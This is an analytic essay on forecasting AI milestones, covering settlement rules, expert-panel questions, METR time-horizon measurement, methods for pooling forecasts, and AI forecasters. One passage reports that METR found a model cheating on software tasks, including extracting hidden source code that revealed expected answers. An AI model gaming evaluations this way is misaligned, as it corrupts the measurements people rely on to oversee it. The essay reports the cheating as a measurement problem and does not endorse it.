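| 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 10.8% |
| 12% | 12.6% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 99% | 89.1% |

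Uncertainty about the test or the settlement rule can shrink the tenfold difference between forecasts of 0.1% and 1% from 2.3 to 0.33 in log-odds, while leaving most of the difference between 10% and 12%.

False yeses cause almost all the loss of precision at low probabilities. If their rate, f, were zero, 0.1% and 1% forecasts of reaching the milestone would become 0.09% and 0.9% forecasts of a yes, still a factor of ten apart. With f at 2%, most yeses at these probabilities are mistakes. After a yes, the chance that a system really reached the milestone is only 31% if the forecaster's belief was 1%, and 4% if it was 0.1%.

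Settlement errors also make fine grades harder to check. By the sample-size formula used earlier, showing that events forecast at 1% happen more often than events forecast at 0.1% takes about 1,100 independent questions at each grade with perfect settlement, and about 6,100 with these error rates.

Readers can't easily work out the forecaster's belief from the published number either. If they see 2.9% and think f, the rate of false yeses, is 1%, the belief must have been about 2.1%. If they think f is 2.5%, the belief was under 0.5%, and if they think f is 3%, no belief could have produced 2.9%. To recover a probability this small, they would have to know f to within a fraction of a percentage point, and nobody has measured it for AI milestones.

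### When a panel is the judge

The LEAP question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress has the same problem, because a panel of experts will settle it. FRI asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that FRI will survey the panel in December 2030, or recruit a similar one if LEAP's membership has changed too much.

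Murphy and colleagues at first reported the experts' average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of that scenario, while a footnote described it as the probability that panelists would choose that scenario. The Effective Altruism Forum writer titotal showed that these two descriptions differ from each other and from the question FRI asked, and that one person can answer all three differently.

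| Question | Best answer in titotal's example |
| --- | --- |
| What is the chance that progress will be rapid? | 23% |
| What is the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice? | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 35% or about 20%, depending on the score |

In the example, the forecaster thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The settlement formula, with m at 10% and f at 20%, therefore gives her a forecast of 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%, that the panel will choose "rapid". If she instead thinks the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong in either case, her forecast is 28%.

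For the share who choose "rapid", titotal imagines a panel of 57 people, of whom 49 would choose it if progress were rapid and 11 would if it were not. (The post gives the second number as 13 in one place, but its results are calculated from 11.) FRI scores answers by squared error, so the forecaster should give the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, which is about 20 people or 35%. If FRI used absolute error instead, she should give the more likely outcome, which is 11 people or about 20%.

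The 35% and 36% are close only by coincidence. Suppose the panel always gets the answer right, but narrowly, so that 55% choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 45% do if it isn't. Someone who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance should then give "rapid" a 23% chance of winning, but expect it to get 47% of the vote.

It is therefore hard to know what the experts' 23% means. If an expert was forecasting the share of the panel that would choose "rapid", and expected the panel to vote as in titotal's example, she believed that rapid progress had only about a 6% chance. If she expected 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" when it was right and 10% when it was wrong, her belief was 16%. If she misread the question and gave her own probability of rapid progress, her belief was 23%.

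One superforecaster said in a forum comment that they had misread the question. titotal thinks many others probably did too, since the scenarios run to more than three pages and nothing at the end reminds respondents what they have to predict. The 2030 panelists may also disagree about what the scenarios mean. Murphy and colleagues summarise the slow-progress scenario as a plateau with few improvements on current abilities, but the scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher.

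FRI corrected the paper to describe the 23% as a share of panelists, but defended the question, mainly because it wants to measure its panelists' accuracy. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, so FRI couldn't score a direct question about it, but it can count votes. Ezra Karger added that the format separates a person's own opinion from the group's. Even if a stubborn panelist will say "rapid" whatever happens, asking him to predict what his peers will say is still useful.

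titotal accepts that some questions should be scoreable, but replies that one number can't separate Bob's views from his peers'. A forecaster might answer 50% because she thinks rapid progress is an even bet and trusts the panel to recognise it, or because she thinks the panel will answer at random. This seems right. FRI's argument is a good reason to ask about the vote, but not a reason to leave out the direct question, which was the one most readers wanted answered. Karger also said that the error had no large effect on the paper's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agrees that a flaw in one of 18 questions doesn't discredit the rest.

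In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about AGI in a clearer format. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists, and the median expert answered 80%. This is unambiguously a probability, but it still depends on both whether AGI arrives and whether the panel is willing to recognise it. FRI's announcement also defines AGI in two ways. In the main text, AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on most non-physical tasks, while in a footnote it has to outperform the best humans. A panel could reasonably say yes under the first definition years before it would under the second.

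### How much a test result can change

A question that settles on a published measurement rather than a vote can still be ambiguous, because AI test results can depend heavily on choices that the question doesn't mention. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than with any public model it had previously tested using the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

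| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

Suppose someone had asked, "Will METR estimate by 30 June 2026 that an AI system has a 50% time horizon of at least 40 hours?" GPT-5.6 Sol would have met the threshold with its cheating attempts discarded or counted as successes, but not with them counted as failures. A strict judge could also have ruled that there was no usable estimate, since METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust.

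The evaluation also shows how a real success could go unrecognised. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR understood the review to be about confidential details and didn't change its conclusions, but it notes that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. A forecaster whose question depends on a METR publication should allow for the possibility that a relevant conclusion is blocked.

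Even without cheating, a model's measured time horizon depends on the method of calculation. Until March 2026, METR's calculation penalized curves that fall steeply as tasks get longer, which METR now considers a mistake. According to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. A model with a published horizon of 15 hours could have dropped to 12, so a question with a threshold of 14 hours would need to specify whether the original or the revised figure counts.

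A model's estimated 50% time horizon can fall when the model does better. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which flattened METR's curve and made it cross 50% at a longer task length. When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% time horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours. The 50% time horizon also falls, from 11 hours and 59 minutes to 7 hours and 11 minutes, when only METR's private tasks are used. Most of that drop comes from excluding a few public machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them, and METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate.

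METR finds that reasonable choices mostly give results within its published confidence intervals, but those intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction. The choice of tasks matters most, and few of the tasks are long. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more. When METR (2026) introduced the current set, it had measured how long people took on 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and had estimated the times for the rest. METR thinks 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

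These choices greatly affect the forecast for an 80% time horizon of 40 hours by the end of 2027. METR finds that reasonable alternative curves can raise recent models' 80% time horizons by up to 100%. Doubling the starting point removes one of the 3.69 doublings that the milestone required in May 2026. With a median doubling time of 5.5 months, this raises the forecast from 48% to 77% without any change in AI systems' capabilities.

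A test score may depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Suppose a system scores 70% with one harness and 95% with another. If a forecasting question asks only whether any system will exceed 90%, it is unclear which score counts.

An organisation may also revise a test's problems after people have forecast scores on it. FRI planned for this when it asked LEAP's panelists about future FrontierMath scores. According to Murphy and colleagues, if Epoch AI altered the existing problems, FRI would pay to test leading models on the original version from April 2025. That would keep the target fixed but preserve any errors in it. If 15% of the original answers were wrong, for instance, a system that solved every problem would score only about 85%. Nearly a quarter of the experts had a median forecast of at least 90% for the end of 2030, which would then be too high even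 for a perfect system.

### Linking old results to new ones

When an organisation replaces a test, forecasters need to know how scores on the old and new versions relate. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines this for METR's two sets of tasks, using the seven systems in its data that METR had measured on both. The paper is a preprint by a single author, so its results need independent checking.

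Costa found that each doubling of the time horizon on the old set corresponded to about 1.21 doublings on the new one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Progress therefore looks faster on the new set, where a doubling time of seven months becomes 5.8 months, or between 5.0 and 6.9 months across the interval. A forecaster who had applied the seven-month figure to the new set would, after this correction, raise the forecast for the 40-hour milestone from 25% to 42%, or to between 27% and 56% across the interval.

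Costa calculates that it would take about 31 systems, rather than seven, to reliably detect a 10% difference between the two scales. His method also treats the old scores as exact, which they aren't. The simplest way to avoid the conversion is to estimate the whole trend from systems measured on the new tasks, as METR now does, but forecasters will face the same problem when METR next changes its tasks.

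In Costa's sample of evidence on AI progress, 52 of 71 quantitative results, or 73%, came from METR. METR had measured 26 of his systems at both 50% and 80% success, which would account for all 52 results, so the sample contains fewer separate measurements than the count implies. A mistake in METR's tasks or methods could therefore affect most of the results in the sample. METR's share partly reflects which systems and tests Costa chose, and he warns that it doesn't describe the whole field. Still, dozens of time horizons that fit a trend give a forecaster much less independent confirmation than their number suggests.

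### Writing better milestone questions

Question writers can prevent many of these disputes by specifying the measurement in advance. Costa recommends that a forecast identify the benchmark version, the exact model, its tools and compute limit, and who or what judges the answers. For a time horizon, the writer should also state how to treat cheating, whether the point estimate has to pass the threshold, and whether later revisions count. The 40-hour question about June 2026 would have had a clear answer if it had counted cheating attempts as failures and accepted estimates that METR doesn't consider robust.

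The writer also needs a plan in case the organisation withdraws or replaces the test. This is especially important for AI, because fast progress makes tests obsolete. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and a milestone has an 80% chance in the fast case and a 20% chance in the slow one, for an overall chance of 50%. The organisation withdraws the test in half of the fast cases, whether or not a system has reached the milestone, and never in the slow case. A forecaster who understands the rule should give these answers:

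| If the organisation withdraws the test | Correct forecast |
| --- | --- |
| The question settles as no | 30% |
| The writer cancels the question, and the forecast covers only the remaining cases | 40% |
| A substitute test gives the right answer | 50% |

Cancelling a question removes cases in which the milestone was likely, so it isn't neutral. A substitute test is better if it is accurate, and FRI names several. For FrontierMath, if nobody can run the original version or nobody has reported a score in the final year, FRI will settle the question with help from at least three outside experts. This makes an answer more likely but brings back the uncertainty of relying on a panel.

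Separate questions about the capability and the settlement show where that uncertainty lies. titotal suggests asking panelists how likely rapid progress is, how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common answer, and what share of the panel would choose it if progress were rapid. FRI could score the forecast of the panel's choice, and readers would also get the probability they care about, that of rapid progress itself. For a test, a forecaster could give her probability of the milestone, the chance of a yes if a system reaches it, and the chance of a yes if none does. The formula then gives her overall forecast. If she publishes 1% for the milestone and 2.9% for the question, readers don't have to guess how much of the 2.9% comes from possible mistakes.

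A forecaster has less incentive to think carefully about her direct forecast of the capability, because it may never be scored. Comparing it with her other answers can still expose contradictions. For example, she contradicts herself if she gives the milestone a 1% chance, expects false yeses 2% of the time, and gives a 0.5% chance that the question resolves yes.

Precise rules can also make a question too narrow to capture the event people care about. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had already released both models,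 so the suspension didn't count. The rule was clear and the institute applied it correctly, but many people who wanted to know when governments would start restricting advanced AI would probably have counted the suspension.

The same conflict affects the 40-hour milestone. A question that accepts only METR's current tasks avoids having to link old and new results, but none of those tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. METR would probably need longer tasks before it could publish a credible estimate of 40 hours, and a question tied to the current set would then settle as no even if AI systems had reached the milestone. Allowing any later set of METR tasks fixes this, but then the forecaster has to guess how results on the new tasks will compare with results on the current ones.

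How strict a settlement rule should be depends on how likely the milestone is. Suppose a stricter rule misses 30% of real successes instead of 10%, but reduces false yeses from 2% to 0.1%. Beliefs of 1% and 0.1% that the milestone will be reached then become forecasts of 0.80% and 0.17%, which are nearly five times apart, whereas the looser rule would make them almost equal. For a milestone with an 80% chance, the stricter rule is worse because it gives a forecast of 56%, compared with 72% under the looser one. False yeses are therefore the main concern when a milestone is very unlikely, and missed successes are the main concern when it is likely.

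A settlement rule can't make a test measure something it wasn't designed to measure. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) explains that a time horizon is not how long an AI system can work independently, and one of the original study's main authors adds that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. Even if a question about METR's estimate has a clear answer, a company may learn little from that answer about whether it can leave an AI system to work alone for a week.

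## How can forecasts be collected and combined so that fine grades mean something?

A forecaster who gives the 40-hour milestone 12% today might have given it 9% or 15% last week. Survey organisers can measure this noise and remove much of it by combining several people's forecasts. But combining doesn't remove errors that everyone shares, so a pooled forecast is often much less certain than its decimals suggest.

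### Collecting the estimates

Forecasters should give their first estimates alone. In a 2011 experiment, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked students in Zurich to estimate facts such as crime figures, and let some of them see other people's answers before trying again. Those students' estimates moved closer together and their confidence rose, but the group didn't become more accurate. An organiser who saw only the later answers could have mistaken the agreement for a sign of accuracy.

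Each forecaster then writes down her reasons. For the 40-hour milestone, these would include the doubling time she assumes, her starting point, and the chance that METR never publishes an estimate. Other people can spot factual mistakes, such as the XPT superforecasters' outdated idea of how well AI did on the MATH benchmark. Researchers have mostly tested written reasons together with discussion, so it is hard to say how much the reasons help on their own.

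Next, the forecasters read one another's estimates and reasons, discuss them, and revise their own numbers in private, so nobody has to defer to a senior colleague or defend an earlier answer. The best evidence for exchanging views comes from the GJP, where people randomly assigned to teams did better. But discussion doesn't always produce agreement. The XPT's experts and superforecasters argued for months and still disagreed widely about AI.

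Asking a forecaster some questions twice shows how noisy her answers are. Suppose the differences between her first and second answers have a standard deviation of 0.4 in log-odds. Since both answers are noisy, the standard deviation of the noise in a single answer is 0.4/√2, or 0.28. For a forecast of 10%, one standard deviation either way gives a range of about 8% to 13%. Forecasts of 10% and 12% are only 0.2 apart in log-odds, so she could easily have given one instead of the other. News may change her mind between the two answers, so the organiser should leave only a short gap, or ask later in the same session for the probability that the event won't happen.

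Averaging the second answer with the first may also improve the forecast. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler found in 2008 that the average of one person's two guesses at a fact was more accurate than either guess. A second guess made immediately helped about a tenth as much as another person's guess would have, and one made three weeks later helped about a third as much. Noise also seems to matter a great deal in real forecasting, since Ville Satopää and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the GJP's methods had improved accuracy mainly by reducing it.

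Finally, the organiser checks whether each person's answers are coherent across dates and thresholds. Someone who gives 12% to a 40-hour horizon by the end of 2027 should give at least 12% to the same horizon by the end of 2028 and to a 20-hour horizon by the end of 2027. These checks don't require an outcome, so they work for unprecedented milestones. Christopher Karvetski and colleagues found in 2013 that giving more weight to people with coherent answers made pooled estimates more accurate, although coherent answers can still all be wrong.

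### IDEA, SHELF and Cooke's weights

Established protocols differ mainly in how they turn individual answers into a group answer. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values and a best estimate. The experts then see everyone's answers without names, discuss them and privately revise their own. The organiser combines the revised answers, usually by taking a plain average. IDEA's developers tried it on questions from IARPA's tournament and reported that discussion generally improved the answers.

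SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, also starts with private judgements and discussion, but the experts then have to agree on one probability distribution. A facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. This lets a group give a good argument more weight than a plain average would, but the result also depends on the facilitator and on who speaks most persuasively. Few studies have directly tested whether the agreed distributions are more accurate than averages.

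Roger Cooke's method weights experts by their performance on ten or more test questions whose answers only the organiser knows. Experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each question. If an expert is calibrated, about one true answer in 20 should fall below her 5th percentile and one in 20 above her 95th. The organiser calculates how plausible her results would be for a perfectly calibrated person. Her weight is this figure multiplied by a measure of how narrow her ranges are. Experts who score too low get no weight.

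In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies. On held-back test questions, performance weights did better in 26 of the studies by a measure that combines calibration with narrowness, but equal weights did better on calibration alone.

For the 40-hour milestone, an organiser could test experts on obscure past benchmark results, then ask them for a probability distribution over METR's longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2027 and read the probability of reaching 40 hours from it. A dozen test questions can expose gross overconfidence, but they can't show that an expert's 12% means something different from her 10%. Skill on the test questions also may not carry over to the milestone forecast, since short-run accuracy in the XPT had almost no correlation with people's long-run forecasts.

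Jackson and colleagues note that all of these methods take a lot of time and usually need an experienced facilitator, and that few people know both AI and the field where someone might use it. Participants in their workshop also thought experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data to calibrate on. IDEA is probably the best default for AI milestones, because it preserves the disagreement between experts and doesn't depend on finding suitable test questions.

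### Pooling five forecasts

Suppose five people give a milestone 3%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%.

| Method | Pooled forecast |
| --- | --- |
| Mean | 15.6% |
| Median | 10% |
| Average log-odds | 11.1% |
| Average log-odds, extremized by a factor of 1.5 | 4.2% |

To average the log-odds, the organiser converts the five forecasts to −3.48, −2.94, −2.20, −1.39 and −0.41, takes their mean, −2.08, and converts it back to a probability. *Extremizing* pushes the result further from 50%, here by multiplying −2.08 by 1.5.

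Each method suits a different explanation of why the forecasters disagree. The mean is correct if one of the five has the right model of AI progress and each is equally likely to be that person. Averaging log-odds makes more sense if they all have the same evidence and each misjudges it by a random amount. The median is useful when some answers may be careless. If the lowest forecast were 0.1% instead of 3%, the median would stay at 10% and the mean would fall only to 15.0%, but the log-odds average would drop to 5.9%. A single forecast of 0% would reduce the log-odds average to 0%, regardless of the other four.

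The XPT provides good evidence for pooling in general. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, that is like moving from the middle of the ranking to the top sixth. The improvement was also more than five times the gap between the tournament's most and least accurate groups, so pooling mattered much more than which group FRI asked.

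Pooled forecasts may need extremizing, which means moving them closer to 0% or 100%, because forecasters may have different evidence. Suppose two people both start from 50%, and each sees a separate test result that is three times as likely if the milestone will be met. Each should say 75%, but someone who had seen both results should say 90%, so their average is too low. The Good Judgment Project (GJP) found that extremizing its pooled forecasts made them more accurate. It helped less with teams, whose members had already shared much of what they knew.

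For unprecedented milestones, extremizing can push the forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose the same two people start from 10%. After each sees a different result, both say 25%, while someone who had seen both results would say 50%. Extremizing their average by a factor of 1.5 lowers it to 16%. Extremizing pushes a forecast away from 50%, but the adjustment should push it away from the probability the forecasters started with, and these are the same only if they started at 50%. Forecasters rarely agree on a starting point for a new AI capability, so the organiser may not know which way to push.

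The XPT's Olympiad question shows how much extremizing can worsen the score of a forecast that is already too low. Extremizing the superforecasters' 2.3% by a factor of 1.5 would have lowered it to 0.36%. When AI reached the gold level, their log score would have been −5.63 instead of −3.77.

### Why more forecasters add more digits than information

Averaging many forecasts produces a stable number with meaningless decimals. To see why, suppose the best forecast anyone could make from the available evidence is 10%. Each forecaster's log-odds differ from the log-odds of that forecast by a private error with a standard deviation of 1, plus a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The shared error might come from a misleading benchmark or a common belief that progress will slow.

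When n people's log-odds are averaged, the private errors partly cancel but the shared error doesn't, so the pooled forecast has an error with a standard deviation of

√(0.5² + 1²/n).

The table compares the resulting range with the one an organiser would calculate if she looked only at how much the forecasters disagree.

| Forecasters | Range calculated from their disagreement | Actual one-standard-deviation range |
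| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 7.5% to 13% | 5.8% to 17% |
| 100 | 9.1% to 10.9% | 6.3% to 15.6% |
| 1,000 | 9.7% to 10.3% | 6.3% to 15.5% |

With 100 forecasters, the pooled forecast could easily be 6% or 16%. Recruiting another 900 would seem to justify reporting a decimal place but would barely narrow that range.

For AI, the shared error may be larger than 0.5. On the XPT's four AI questions, the experts' odds were about 3.5 times the superforecasters', a difference of 1.25 in log-odds. At least one group must therefore have been more than 0.6 away from the best forecasts, whatever those would have been.

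The organiser can't measure the shared error from the forecasts themselves, because people who are all wrong in the same way will agree with each other. But she can try to reduce it by recruiting people who use different methods and evidence. Ten people who reach their forecasts in different ways may be more useful than a thousand who have all extended the same METR chart. Jackson and colleagues similarly suggest keeping several risk models with different assumptions and treating disagreement between them as a sign of which assumptions matter most.

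### Questions that settle late or never

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters little reason to work hard on a question that settles in 2050. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose paying them to predict each other's forecasts instead. The organiser divides people with good records into two groups that can't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. A forecaster who expects the other group to work carefully and reach a sensible answer does best by working out that answer herself.

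The method can fail if forecasters expect each other to be lazy. In an example by Karger and colleagues, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, and none of them would gain by changing her answer. But if the others know that at least one person always does careful research, they have to do it too if they want to win. This assumes that careful people will reach the same answer, which is doubtful for AI milestones.

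A forecaster may also have to ignore an obscure report that only she has read, because using it would take her further from the other group's median. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the report, the chance that nobody finds it is only 0.5%. But whoever finds it must persuade enough teammates to move the median.

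In the first of two studies, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, to ordinary scoring against outcomes, or to a control group with neither incentive. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group. In the second study, groups of skilled forecasters estimated how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The groups ranked the policies similarly, and Karger and colleagues consider the rankings sensible in hindsight. But nobody can observe how many people would have died under each policy, so only the first study tested accuracy directly.

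Because reciprocal scoring rewards agreement, it can't penalise a shared error, and it penalises anyone who corrects one. In the XPT, a superforecaster who believed an Olympiad gold had a 10% chance, but expected the other superforecasters to say 2%, would have earned more by predicting 2%. The method also discourages fine grades. Someone who believes 12% but expects the other group's median to be a round 10% has an incentive to answer 10%.

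This makes reciprocal scoring better suited to rewarding effort than to deciding who is right. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock want to use such methods alongside ordinary scores and extend them to other questions with no objective answer, such as which explanations are most insightful.

*Conditional trees* connect a distant question to others that resolve sooner. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance by 2040. She gives a near-term event a 25% chance, and would raise her milestone forecast to 28% if it happens and lower it to 4% if it doesn't. These numbers are consistent, because 25% of 28% plus 75% of 4% is 10%. She expects that learning whether the event happens would improve her Brier score on the 2040 question by about 0.011. If a different event, also with a 25% chance, would move her forecast only to 13% or 9%, the expected improvement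 would be 0.0003, so the question about the first event is 36 times as informative.

In 2024, FRI tested a way of finding such questions. It interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who produced 75 questions whose answers would change their views on AI risk. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100. Measured by how much they expected the answers to change their forecasts, the average interview question that settled by 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. But these eight people could be wrong about which events matter.

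When the near-term question settles, the organiser can score the 25% and check whether the forecaster updates as she said she would. The 28% and 4% remain untested until 2040. They also don't show what causes what. Karger and colleagues describe someone who expects more COVID-19 deaths if the government requires masks, because governments are more likely to require masks when a pandemic is bad. That conditional forecast can be correct even if masks save lives, so it is a poor guide to whether to require them.

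### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can forecast hundreds of questions quickly, to any number of decimal places. They also make noise easy to measure. For example, Metaculus had each of its own bots answer every question five times and combined the answers.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) claimed that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench. The top system at the time, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which FRI considers a better test of judgement than questions about data series such as share prices. FRI also tested whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall, and got a p-value of 0.41.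 A difference this small could easily arise by chance if they were equally accurate, but the test doesn't prove that they are.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that FRI was comparing new AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024, working mostly alone and with little updating. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the criticism is fair. FRI acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for the different questions becomes less reliable over time, and plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a superforecaster adds that if FRI keeps testing new systems, one of them will eventually pass by luck.

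Earlier comparisons may have been unfair to the AI systems. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that it compared a single language model's forecast with a crowd's median. This objection no longer applies to the leading system, Cassi's, which pools forecasts itself.

Good Judgment also raised the possibility that AI systems do well by copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question, and FRI had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that someone who submitted the prices unchanged would score 70.9 on ForecastBench's index, where always answering 50% scores 50. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6.

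Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were given. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters did when tested individually. FRI's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, and would have done better still by copying it exactly. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their reasons.

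Copying therefore can't explain all of Cassi's score, but it could explain most of what many other systems achieve. If a system answers 36.4% because the market price was 36%, the precision comes mostly from the traders. Most unprecedented AI capabilities have no busy market to copy.

Good Judgment cited Metaculus's tournaments as further evidence in favor of human forecasters, because professionals had led the tournaments "by a large margin". The results for early 2026 no longer show a large margin. Metaculus compared ten professionals with the ten best bots on 99 questions, using each team's median forecast for yes/no questions. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals' probability. The bots averaged −1.25 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), which is equivalent to giving the outcome 49.4% when the professionals gave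 it 50%. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots had averaged −20, equivalent to giving it 41%.

Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Pooling forecasts helped the bots, but only to a limited extent. The best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten scored around −2, but larger teams did worse. Metaculus thinks larger teams did worse because they include weaker bots. Shared errors could also limit the gains from pooling, since nine of the ten best-performing bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey used the same model, GPT-5.4.

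In a 2024 paper, Daniel Paleka and colleagues tested whether language models' answers to related forecasting questions obeyed the rules of probability. Models with more consistent answers tended to have better Brier scores. The team also published a set of consistency questions that settle in 2028, so researchers can test whether this relationship holds over several years.

*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to FRI's panel of the same name, describes a method in which a language model judges how well each piece of evidence fits each possible answer, without seeing the other evidence or making a forecast. Bayes' rule then combines these judgements with a starting probability. On most measures, this produced better forecasts than letting the model read all the same evidence at once. Anyone can remove one piece of evidence and see how much the forecast changes.

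The method also tries to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the starting probability is 10%, and two news articles report the same METR result, which is three times as likely if the milestone will be met as if it won't. Treating the articles as independent raises the forecast to 50%, while counting the result once raises it to 25%. Chen and colleagues have the model label the source of each item and keep only one item per source. Human forecasters could do the same.

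None of this work shows that AI systems can forecast unprecedented AI capabilities years ahead. Metaculus's tournament included questions about AI, but all its questions settled within months. The examples Metaculus gives concern company filings and government decisions, and it reports results by type of answer, not by subject. Jackson and colleagues point out that ForecastBench hasn't targeted the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. Chen and colleagues tested their method on a mix of forecasting and information-seeking tasks.

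Testing AI systems on old milestones wouldn't settle the matter either, because a current model may already know from its training data that AI won gold at the Olympiad in 2025, even if a researcher asks it to pretend that the year is 2022. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites this problem as a reason to distrust several claims that AI has beaten superforecasters, since they rely on questions that had already resolved. Jackson and colleagues also raise the problem of circularity when language models estimate the risks of systems much like themselves. If their training data overstates or understates what AI can do, many models could make the same mistake.

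### How readers treat precise numbers

Many intelligence officials worry that numerical probabilities encourage leaders to take risks by making guesses look more scientific than they are. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this with 407 national security officials and about 3,000 members of the public. In one experiment, participants read about possible missions, such as rescuing hostages from a compound in Syria. Half read that the hostages were "likely" to be there, and the other half read that there was a 65% chance.

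Numbers made people more cautious. Among 199 officials who considered only the hostage rescue, average support for it on a seven-point scale was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers. Support for waiting for more information rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The public also became less willing to act. Among the other 208 officials, who considered three different missions, average support fell by only 0.10, which wasn't statistically significant.

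This is good evidence against the fear that numbers encourage rash decisions, but it doesn't prove that readers understood the risks better. They may have read the words as higher probabilities than the numbers. The rescue also had an 80%, or "very likely", chance of success if the hostages were there, so its overall chance of success was 52%. An earlier review found that people typically take "likely" to mean 69% and "very likely" to mean 85%, which would make the overall chance 59%.

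Numbers had a worse effect on the people making the estimates. In a second experiment, participants used either percentages or seven phrases to judge how likely 35 statements were to be true. Most of the statements were factual, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. The officials had 14% worse Brier scores with percentages, because they gave too many answers near 0% and 100%. The gap shrank to 6% when Friedman and colleagues scored the answers using the phrases' usual meanings, and there was no significant difference among the better half of participants. They also rounded the percentages to match the phrases, so the comparison couldn't show any benefit from finer grades.

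Training might reduce this overconfidence. The GJP's hour of training did, and *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports that in a study of 1,894 national security officials, two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements.

Friedman and colleagues compared numbers with words, so their experiments don't show how readers would react to 11.1% instead of "about 10%". But Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer found in 2014 that people assume someone who gives a more precise estimate is more confident. An organiser who averages 100 forecasts and publishes 11.1% may therefore mislead readers into thinking she can rule out 6% or 16%.
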